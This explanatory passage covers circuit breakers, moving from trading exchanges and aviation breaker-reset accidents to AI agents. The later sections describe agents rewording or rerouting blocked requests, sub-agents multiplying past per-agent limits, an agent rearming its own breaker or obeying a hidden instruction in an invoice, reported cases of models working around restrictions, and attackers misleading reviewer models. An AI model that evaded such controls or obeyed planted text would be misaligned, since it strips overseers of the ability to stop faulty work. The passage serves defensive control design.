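| First trip for any other reason | A risk manager | A tested cause and repair, or a restart plan with a small maximum loss |
| Second trip on the same day | A risk manager and a senior engineer from another team | An examination of both trips and a tested repair |
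| Third trip on the same day | A senior executive, normally not before the next day | A written review of all three trips |

In a firm covered by RTS 6, everyone in the second column would have to be a designated staff member.

This plan suits breakers that rarely trip. A market maker whose outdated quotes trip a breaker several times a day needs a two-stage breaker, so that people deal only with the trips that latch.

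### How exchanges let firms resume

Exchanges differ in what a firm must do after a breach, and some methods are easy for a program to use.

| Control | How the firm resumes | Can a program do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Cboe options, trip on one security | Sends a tagged order or a reset message | Yes |
| Cboe options, trip on all of a firm's trading | By default, contacts the trade desk | No |
| Cboe shares, breach of a value limit | Raises the limit above its current exposure | Not through Cboe's web programming interface |
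| Cboe shares, lockout the firm imposed on itself | Sends a reset message | Yes |
| NYSE options, too many trips across all securities | E-mails the trade desk, waits for approval, then approves each security that contributed to the final trip | No |

NYSE Arca found reset requests arriving within two milliseconds, so letting firms resume by message can amount to an automatic reset. Requiring a call to a trade desk prevents this. The exchange's staff can then confirm that a person is asking to resume, but they usually can't see inside the firm's software, so they have to rely on the firm to have fixed the fault.

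Cboe's specification for its share exchanges is unusual because a firm that breaches a value limit can't reset it. Someone has to raise the limit before the firm can trade again that day. These are level trips, because they measure the value of trades and, in some cases, open orders.

An advantage of this rule over resetting the count to zero is that the day's total still includes everything traded before the breach. Suppose a firm has a $10 million limit on the gross value of its trades and breaches it at $10.1 million. Resetting the count would allow another $10 million of trades, while raising the limit to $11 million would allow only another $900,000.

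But the rule also leaves the firm with a looser limit after every recovery. A person in a hurry may raise it to $100 million to avoid another interruption, and a faulty program could then trade almost $90 million more. The electrical rules, by contrast, forbid people to modify a circuit's overcurrent protection beyond what the installation rules allow, even temporarily.

A firm may need to raise a limit to reduce its risk. If it breaches a net limit by buying too much, Cboe rejects its new orders, including orders to sell. The firm can still sell on another company's exchange, but it must raise the limit before it can sell on the blocked one. The faulty program may then use the higher limit to buy more before anyone can sell, so the firm should keep its own breaker latched on that program.

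Raising the limit could also delete the firm's other limits by accident. When a firm uploads a file of its risk rules, Cboe deletes any existing rule that the file leaves out, so a file containing only the new limit could remove all the others. The firm should prepare complete files in advance, with small increases that the risk department has already approved. It can upload its normal limits for the next trading day at the same time.

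Cboe also lets a trading firm separate duties by giving control of its limits to its clearing firm, which settles its trades and may bear losses if the trading firm can't pay. The trading firm can then see its limits but can't raise them. Whether or not it does so, both firms can receive e-mails when the total reaches 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of a limit, so the clearing firm may be able to ask about a problem before the breach.

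### When people rearm by reflex

Frequent false trips teach people to rearm without thinking, which is a strong objection to manual latches. Suppose a breaker trips once every trading day and 2% of the trips come from real faults, or about five a year. Someone who always rearms at once is right 49 times out of 50, and a new employee has about a 65% chance of finishing their first month without seeing a real fault. The delay then costs money on every false trip, while the latch gives little protection when a fault is real.

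In aviation, resetting a breaker can become routine. Electrical breakers protect the aircraft's wiring, and a pilot resets them by pushing in a button. On 9 July 2007, the pilot of a Cessna 310R owned by the motor-racing organisation NASCAR noticed a burning smell and a weather radar fault, and pulled out the radar's breaker. The smell went away, and the aircraft flew on safely for more than an hour.

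After landing, the pilot left the breaker out, put a written report on the throttle controls and told the maintenance staff. Managers discussed the problem, but nobody examined the aircraft. Two other pilots took off in it the next morning. They reported a problem after about ten minutes and crashed two minutes later. The crash killed both pilots and three people on the ground.

*Safety Recommendation* (2009), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, concludes that one of the pilots had probably pushed the breaker back in, though the damage was too severe to confirm this physically. Many private pilots pushed breakers back in as a routine before a flight, and the aircraft's engine-start checklist included the line "Circuit Breakers—IN". Someone had pulled this breaker by hand, so the case is evidence about routine resetting rather than about fatigue from false trips.

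Pilots also had a long-standing rule that they could reset a tripped breaker once, on the theory that a lasting fault would trip it again. The NTSB considers this flawed because damage to wiring accumulates and cutting the power only pauses it, so the second trip may come after a fire has started. Unwanted trading positions can build up in a similar way, so a firm that allows one easy restart should first check what positions the earlier bursts of trading have left.

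*Resetting Tripped Circuit Breakers* (2009), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes a pilot who reset the landing gear breaker six times in June 2007. The gear seized partway out, and the nose gear collapsed on landing. The report also lists a 2006 case in which a reset caused a fire behind an instrument panel. These are individual accidents, so they don't show how often pilots reset breakers without a reason or how much false trips contribute to the habit.

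The problem persisted partly because old advice remained in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in January 2004 against resetting a breaker without knowing why it had tripped. Many airlines changed their procedures, but many private pilots may never have read the warning, and some aircraft manuals contradicted it. In May 2007, two months before the crash, a magazine for student pilots still recommended resetting a tripped breaker once.

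### Remedies for reflexive rearming

The best remedy is to reduce false trips by setting better limits or adding an automatic first stage for trips that the firm's records show to be harmless. The firm can then make it harder for people to approve the remaining restarts without thinking.

The FAA's *Fire Hazard in Resetting Circuit Breakers (C/Bs)* (2009) recommends replacing the "Circuit breakers-In" line in checklists with an instruction to check the breakers and not to reset any with a related maintenance problem. Trading firms can have the same fault in their morning checklists and installation scripts. A line such as "make sure all breakers are armed" can lead someone to clear a latch only to complete the list. The line should instead read "report any breaker that is not armed", and scripts should not have permission to rearm any breaker.

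The firm also has to find and correct old instructions. Otherwise, an engineer who doesn't know the policy has changed may follow a troubleshooting page that lists rearming as the first thing to try.

The reason for a stop should be visible wherever someone can end it. The NTSB notes that NASCAR should have labelled the radar and put a collar on its breaker before flying the aircraft with the radar still installed. The collar would have kept anyone from pushing the breaker in unnoticed. On a trading screen, the equivalent is a locked rearm button with the trip number, the suspected cause and the investigator's name beside it. The system could also require the approver to enter the number of unwanted trades from the exchange's record, so that they have to look it up.

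The FAA recommends that pilots never reset a circuit breaker for non-essential equipment in flight. They may reset one for essential equipment once, after at least a minute, if they need that equipment and there is no smoke or burning smell. On the ground, EASA wants the crew to work with maintenance staff and to know the cause before any reset.

A trading firm can make a similar list in advance, so that people under pressure won't have to argue about which programs are essential. A program that hedges the firm's existing positions may be essential during trading hours, so an approver might restart it at a low limit before the investigation is complete. A program that only looks for new profits can usually stay stopped until the next day.

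### Signs that rearming has become a formality

A firm can check its rearm records for signs of reflex, though each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time from trip to rearm | Most rearms take less time than reading the evidence would | The evidence arrives automatically and the trips are simple |
| Causes in the record | Many are blank, "unknown" or copied from earlier trips | One known harmless problem keeps recurring |
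| Repeat trips within an hour | They are common after a recorded repair | A busy market lasts for hours |
| Refusals | Approvers never refuse a request | Engineers send only well-prepared requests |
| Limits after a rearm | They rise and don't come back down | The business has grown |
| Rearms per person | One person approves nearly all of them | That person works most of the shifts |

Suppose a breaker latched 40 times in three months. Staff rearmed it within two minutes on 30 of those occasions, and it tripped again within an hour on 12. The records list "busy market" as the cause of 28 trips, and approvers granted every request. If they would normally refuse one request in ten, the chance of 40 approvals is about 1.5%. The firm should compare the 28 "busy market" trips with its order records to see whether the market was busy.

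A firm should be careful about turning these measures into targets. If staff have to take at least five minutes, some will simply wait five minutes. If they have to give a cause, they may choose the first one on the menu. A more reliable check is to have someone outside the team pick several rearms each month and try to reach the same decision from the saved evidence.

### A rearm drill

A drill can recreate the pressure at Goldman on a test system with a simulated exchange. The night before, the organisers install a change and tell the desk but not the monitoring team. The drill starts half an hour before the market opens. The program starts sending orders at one fixed price, and the breaker trips.

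The person on duty should check the stop against the exchange's record, find the identical prices and ask the desk what has changed. Ten minutes before the open, an actor playing a senior trader calls to say that the bank is losing customers and that somebody has already approved a restart. The person on duty should refuse until the approval appears in the system. If they rearm the breaker, the simulated program sends another burst and trips it again, and the organisers see whether a second request goes to a more senior approver.

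Other drills should use false trips. If every drill contains a fault, staff learn that they pass by refusing to restart, and they may then keep a healthy system stopped for hours. In one false-trip drill, all the orders match real customers' instructions, and the team has to show this and restart the program safely before the market opens. The main approver should sometimes be unreachable, so that the drill also tests whether the deputy's login works.

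The drill's organisers record how long each step takes, what evidence people look at and who makes the decision. If the team needs 25 minutes to match the firm's trades with the exchange's record, the firm can automate that step before a real trip. The drill should continue until the lower limit has been in force for the full watching period and someone has restored the normal limit, because these steps are easy to forget once trading has resumed.

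## Breakers for AI agents

When a gateway refuses an order, a faulty trading program usually sends the same order again. An AI agent may instead reword the request, try another tool or pass the job to another agent. Ugbomeh (2026), in *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers*, argues that this persistence makes agents valuable and dangerous, and that instructions in a prompt aren't enough to stop them.

The breaker therefore belongs in a gateway between the agent and everything it uses. Both tool calls and calls to the language model should pass through the gateway, because an agent with blocked tools can keep spending money on the model while it looks for a way around the block. If the gateway also holds the passwords and keys for the tools, the agent can't bypass it.

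### What to count

| What the breaker counts | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Long loops of any kind | Harm that takes only a few calls |
| Near-identical calls | Repeated e-mails, orders or payments | Loops that do something different each time |
| Writes (changes to files or records) | Mass edits and deletions | Floods of searches |
| Payments, by number and value | Duplicate or unexpected payments | Other kinds of damage |
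| New sub-agents | Agents that keep starting more agents | One agent that loops alone |
| Refused calls | Attempts to get around a restriction | Harmful calls that nothing refuses |
| Spending on the model | Expensive loops | Cheap but harmful actions |

Counting identical calls rarely works for agents, because a language model may word the same request differently each time. The gateway should compare only the details that determine the effect. For a payment, these are the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. It should ignore free text, timestamps and reference numbers the agent makes up. It should also take the invoice number from the company's accounts, because the agent might write "INV-0412" in one payment and "412" in the next.

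The number of calls is a poor guide to spending on the model. As freeCodeCamp explains in a tutorial on agent loops, an agent that retries sends the model everything from its earlier attempts again. If each step adds t tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for, then n steps use about

t × n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent processes all the earlier ones again, ten steps use 55,000 tokens and 100 steps use about five million. Ugbomeh's sample code stops a run at 25 tool calls, 50,000 tokens or two minutes. The token limit would trip at about the tenth step, long before the limit on calls.

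The gateway should add up spending as it happens, because cloud billing alerts run about a day behind. InfoQ (2026) reports that this delay lets an agent, or someone using a stolen agent password, spend thousands of dollars before anyone notices. An agent that spends $200 an hour, for example, would spend $4,800 before an alert arrived a day later. In one case InfoQ describes, documented by the network engineer Lan Tian, an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning a hobbyist network.

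### One count for the whole family

An agent can often start sub-agents to do parts of a task. If each has its own limit, the combined total can become very large. Microsoft's *AI settings reference* lists a default limit of 25 requests for the agent in the code editor Visual Studio Code. Users can let sub-agents start their own sub-agents, up to five levels deep, though this is off by default.

Suppose a system used the same numbers but counted each agent's requests separately. If each agent spent five of its 25 requests on starting sub-agents, five levels of sub-agents would bring the total to 3,906 agents and 97,650 requests, without any agent exceeding its limit.

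The breaker therefore needs one count for the whole family: the first agent and every sub-agent it starts, directly or indirectly. The gateway can give the first agent a family ID and attach the same ID to every sub-agent. Agents shouldn't choose the ID, because an agent that picked a new one would get a new allowance. A trip should stop the whole family, since the remaining agents may be working on the same mistaken plan.

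Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a spending limit of this kind for unattended runs, which also counts spending by sub-agents. Once the total reaches the limit, Claude Code starts no more sub-agents and stops any still running in the background. Spending can go somewhat over the limit, so Anthropic advises leaving headroom.

### How work restarts after a stop

The same spending limit doesn't include money spent in a conversation before someone resumes it. Claude Code's optional limit on turns, or steps, has a similar gap. If another message is waiting when the limit ends the work, the agent starts on that message with a new allowance of turns.

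A scheduled job can restart an agent after a trip without anyone deciding to. The freeCodeCamp tutorial recommends running its agent on a schedule, and each run creates a new breaker with a limit of five turns and 15,000 tokens. A run that trips the breaker stops, but the next run starts with an untripped one. If runs start every ten minutes, the breaker in effect resets automatically after a ten-minute cool-off, and a fault can use about 2.2 million tokens a day.

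Retry queues do the same. Many companies use queues that hand a task out again if no agent reports finishing it. When a breaker stops an agent halfway through a task, the queue gives the task to another agent, which may be in a new family with a count of zero.

The stored latch therefore has to cover the job as well as the agents doing it. The scheduler, the queue and whatever starts new sessions should all read the latch before they start work. The gateway should check it too, in case somebody forgets to connect one of them to the latch.

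### NVSentinel and C1

NVIDIA's NVSentinel is a working example of automated repair with a latch. It looks for faults in machines with GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and takes faulty machines out of service. An AI agent might make the same kind of decision, though NVSentinel isn't one. If a health check is wrong, NVSentinel could take most of a healthy cluster out of service.

According to NVIDIA's *Circuit Breaker*, the breaker trips by default when NVSentinel has withdrawn half the GPU machines within any five-minute period. A company can also set a maximum number of machines, and the breaker then uses whichever limit is lower. With limits of 10% and 20 machines, the breaker for a 300-machine cluster trips at 20 machines instead of 30. It never resets itself. Like other frequency trips, it can miss a slow fault, such as a bad health check that withdraws machines gradually.

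After a trip, NVSentinel stops taking machines out of service but finishes repairs already under way. It also stops returning machines to service, because the blocked part of the program handles reports of recovery as well as reports of faults. A machine can therefore appear healthy on the monitoring screen but still be unavailable. At the default setting, the first fault on a cluster with one or two GPU machines trips the breaker, and the faulty machine stays out of service until someone intervenes. NVIDIA advises switching the breaker off on single-machine and test clusters.

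NVIDIA's *Runbook* tells staff to look for a pattern in the faults, return healthy machines to service, and fix the cause before they reset the breaker. They must also decide whether to discard the fault reports that arrived during the stop or let NVSentinel process them all, which may trip the breaker again. After the reset, they watch the cluster for 15 to 30 minutes.

NVSentinel keeps the latch in a stored record, but deleting that record also resets the breaker. When the program next starts, it creates a new, untripped record and processes the whole backlog. The earlier start-up rule would keep the system stopped instead, which matters most where an agent has permission to delete files.

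C1, whose software automates changes to staff accounts, has a latching breaker that trips when an automation runs too often, which suits agents with a queue of tasks. C1's *Automation circuit breaker* lets a customer limit how many times an automation can run in a sliding window of an hour, a day, a week or 30 days. If the automation exceeds the limit, C1 pauses it and holds new tasks in a queue. A person then reviews the queue and either runs or cancels everything in it.

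Cancelling the queued tasks and running them both reset the breaker and restart its count. Cancelling requires a reason, which goes into the audit log, but the instructions include no such requirement for running the queue. For an agent that pays invoices, a reason is more important for running the queue, because payments may be hard to recover, while cancelled tasks can usually run later. The person would also need to decide on each invoice separately, since one queue can contain both genuine tasks and duplicates.

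### Coding agents that stop after refusals

Some coding agents now use a second AI model to check risky actions, and hand over to a person when it refuses too many. In Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic sets the limit at three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and users can't change it. Once the limit is reached, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. If the user approves the action, automatic mode resumes.

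The limit works as a latch only when someone is there to respond. In an unattended run with no way to prompt a person, Claude Code blocks the refused action but lets the agent keep working, even after the agent reaches the limit.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a firmer stop. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex ends the current turn after its reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed in that turn. A turn is all the work the agent does in response to one message, and the count restarts with the next message. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again.

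The second limit in each product catches agents that mix allowed and refused actions. If an agent's actions are repeatedly refused twice and then approved once, it never reaches three refusals in a row, but Codex would stop it at the 14th review and Claude Code at the 29th. If only one action in six is refused, Codex's window never contains more than nine refusals, so Codex would never stop the agent. Claude Code would stop it after about 115 reviews, when the session total reaches 20 refusals.

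Other products now stop agents less often. GitHub (2026) describes an "Autopilot" setting in Visual Studio Code that lets agents approve their own actions and retry after errors until they finish the task. A company that uses such a setting needs a breaker outside the product.

| Control | Limit | Effect of a trip | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVSentinel | Half the GPU machines in five minutes, by default | No more withdrawals or returns to service | A person resets the breaker |
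| C1 | A chosen number of runs in an hour, day, week or 30 days | New tasks wait in a queue | A person runs or cancels the queue |
| Claude Code, automatic mode | Three refusals in a row or 20 in a session | The user has to approve actions, but unattended runs continue | The user approves the refused action |
| Codex, automatic review | Three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews | The turn ends | The next message starts a new count |

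### Automatic recovery or a person's decision

Current guidance differs on how agents should restart. *Circuit Breaker (Agent)*, a glossary entry from the security company PointGuard AI, recommends breakers that "self-heal once the underlying condition clears". Ugbomeh wants a serious trip to end the run, and a less serious one to pause it until a person approves or the agent moves to a restricted environment. TechTarget takes a middle position, recommending mild responses to small problems. If a financial agent misdirects transactions, however, TechTarget would block it until staff have restored the last working configuration and investigated further.

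Two examples show when a breaker should reset automatically and when it should stay tripped until someone resets it. The first is a research agent that can only search and read public web pages, with a breaker that trips at 60 searches in a minute. If each five-minute stop costs $10 of an analyst's time and another burst of searches costs $2, then by the earlier break-even formula an automatic reset is cheaper unless more than 83% of trips come from faults that last longer than the cool-off.

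The second agent pays invoices. Most invoices aren't due for days, so a five-minute stop costs perhaps $1. Another burst of duplicate payments might cost $5,000 in lost money and staff time. A latch is then cheaper if more than one trip in 5,000 comes from a lasting fault.

PointGuard AI's advice therefore suits the research agent, but "clears" needs a definition. If a website was down and is now responding, the condition has cleared. A low search count during the stop doesn't show that, because the stop itself lowers the count, as it does for any breaker that trips on frequency. The glossary also lists unusual spending and drift from the agent's goal as reasons to trip, and these can disappear during a stop too.

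Automatic recovery is more likely to work for an agent than for an ordinary program, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. A second attempt may avoid a mistake that an ordinary program would repeat. Starting a new conversation may help further, because the old one contains the steps that led to the loop, but the family's count must carry over to the new conversation.

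The research agent still needs a latch as a second stage. It could restart by itself after the first two trips, then latch at the third trip in a day or once it has spent $50. A research agent that can also read confidential files should be treated like the invoice agent, because it could reveal their contents in a web search, which a restart would not undo.

### Why the agent must not be able to rearm

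The error that made an agent trip the breaker may also make it misjudge the trip. For example, an agent that has misread the bank's reply and treats each payment as failed will also treat the trip as a false alarm and rearm the breaker so that it can pay again. An agent may also read text from strangers, such as an invoice with a hidden instruction to clear any stop before paying.

An agent that understands the stop still has a task to finish. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) say in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this puts pressure on the main agent to treat a request for approval as another obstacle, and they give it as a reason for separating the reviewer from the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases of Claude models working around restrictions. TechTarget's claim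 that an agent able to ignore a kill switch always will is too strong, but a designer doesn't need to know how often this happens if the agent cannot rearm the breaker.

The agent's login should therefore have no permission to change the latch, delete its record, raise a limit, edit the scheduler or create a new login that can do any of these. Claude Code's reviewing model blocks some of these actions by default, including granting permissions and typing commands into Claude Code's own controls. That is useful, but the reviewing model can make mistakes, whereas an action always fails if the login lacks permission for it. A company can test these restrictions by trying each forbidden action with the agent's login.

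After a trip, the gateway should tell the agent that a person has to restart the work and that it should not retry. Codex similarly tells its agent after a refusal not to seek the same result another way. The agent may still ask for a restart and give its reasons.

### A second AI as investigator or approver

A second AI can be very useful for investigating a trip because it can read thousands of lines of logs in minutes, compare them with the bank's record and list recent changes. It needs only read access. The main danger is a convincing but wrong explanation, so each statement in its account should link to the log entry or bank record that supports it. The logs may also contain the hidden instruction that misled the first agent.

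Letting the second AI approve the restart is harder to justify, though some evidence supports it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Claude Code's reviewing model blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial examples in which an agent overstepped.

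These figures come from companies that sell the products, and they concern single commands rather than restarts. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic found that, in normal use, people approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A decision to rearm is rare and comes with a written case, so it is more like a plan than a routine request. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

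Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could sometimes mislead the OpenAI reviewer, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. Ugbomeh advises against using a second model as the final judge, because the same evidence should always lead to the same decision. An AI approver may also make the same mistake as the first agent, especially if both use the same model.

For an agent that makes payments, the second AI could be allowed to refuse a restart but not to approve one. In the earlier example, one human approver let through a bad restart in 2% of requests. If an AI independently caught 90% of those, the figure would fall to 0.2%. The check takes seconds, far less time than waiting for a second person. As with two human approvers, the person should decide before seeing the AI's answer.

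For the read-only research agent, the second AI could approve restarts within the daily spending limit, since a wrong decision costs only a few dollars.

### An invoice agent, from trip to rearm

Suppose a company's agent pays about 40 invoices a day. For each invoice, it starts a sub-agent that checks the invoice against the order, pays it through the bank and marks it as paid in the accounts. The busiest ten minutes of the past year had four payments, so the gateway trips at the sixth payment in ten minutes, counted across the agent and all its sub-agents. It also trips at the second identical payment.

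One morning the bank changes its software. It still accepts each payment but replies "pending" instead of "paid". The sub-agents treat this as a failure and send the payment again. Each attempt has a new reference number, so no two payments are identical and the second limit doesn't trip.

At 9:07, the sixth payment trips the breaker. The gateway blocks the family, stores the latch and alerts the finance team. A scheduled run at 9:30 reads the latch and exits. Invoices keep arriving by e-mail and wait in the queue.

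An engineer saves the conversations before closing the sub-agents, because a sudden stop can leave gaps. Anthropic notes, for example, that an unattended Claude Code run ended with the usual termination signal leaves its current turn unfinished and records no result. The last conversation might therefore end after the payment but before the bank's reply, so the team uses the bank's record to find out what happened to each invoice.

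| Invoice | Bank's record | Company's accounts | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, $4,200 | Three payments | Unpaid | Marks it as paid and tries to recover two payments |
| B, $1,800 | Two payments | Unpaid | Marks it as paid and tries to recover one payment |
| C, $9,500 | One payment | Unpaid | Marks it as paid |
| D, $2,600 | No payment | In progress | Returns it to the queue |

The company has sent $25,700 for invoices worth $15,500, so it has to recover $10,200. The team immediately contacts the bank, which may still be able to cancel a pending payment. Otherwise the company has to ask the suppliers for refunds.

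The accounts matter as much as the money because they show A, B and C as unpaid. Even a perfectly repaired agent would pay all three again, sending another $15,500. A trading firm has the same problem with unrecorded trades, but an agent's conversations can also contain the mistake. The old conversations record the payments as failed, so the team closes them permanently and will start the repaired agent with new ones.

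A second AI reads the saved conversations and suggests that the word "pending" in the bank's replies caused the duplicate payments. The engineer tests this explanation on a simulated bank, and the agent pays twice in 13 of 20 trials. After the engineer adds an instruction that "pending" means the bank has accepted the payment, the agent pays twice in only 1 of 20. At 40 invoices a day, that rate would still mean about two duplicate payments a day.

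So the engineer also changes the gateway to identify each payment by the supplier and the invoice number in the accounts, and to refuse a second payment for the same invoice. The gateway saves these details before it sends the payment. If it crashes between the two steps, the invoice may stay unpaid until someone checks with the bank, which is better than paying it twice. In another 20 trials, the engineer makes the agent repeat every payment, and the gateway refuses every repeat.

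By noon, 11 new invoices have arrived. One is due that day, so a clerk pays it by hand and records it in the accounts before the restart. The team cancels the queued retries for A, B and C. The cancellation has to be permanent, or the queue may bring them back. NVSentinel handles this by storing a cut-off time. NVIDIA says later restarts ignore unresolved reports from before that time.

The ten remaining new invoices and invoice D are ready to run. Paying all 11 at once would trip the breaker again even if the agent were working properly, so the queue will release one every six minutes, which takes an hour. At that pace a healthy agent makes at most two payments in any ten minutes, so the team lowers the limit to three.

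A finance manager who isn't responsible for the agent checks the bank's record, the corrected accounts and the results of the trials, then rearms the breaker for that trip. Rearming doesn't reset the day's payment count. A clerk compares each payment with the bank's record for the rest of the day.

The new instruction still fails about once in 20 invoices, so the gateway should refuse about two duplicates a day. The team records these refusals and sets a separate limit of five a day. If the bank changes its replies again, the agent may start repeating payments more often. The breaker will then latch at the fifth refusal in a day, before any duplicate payment has left the company.
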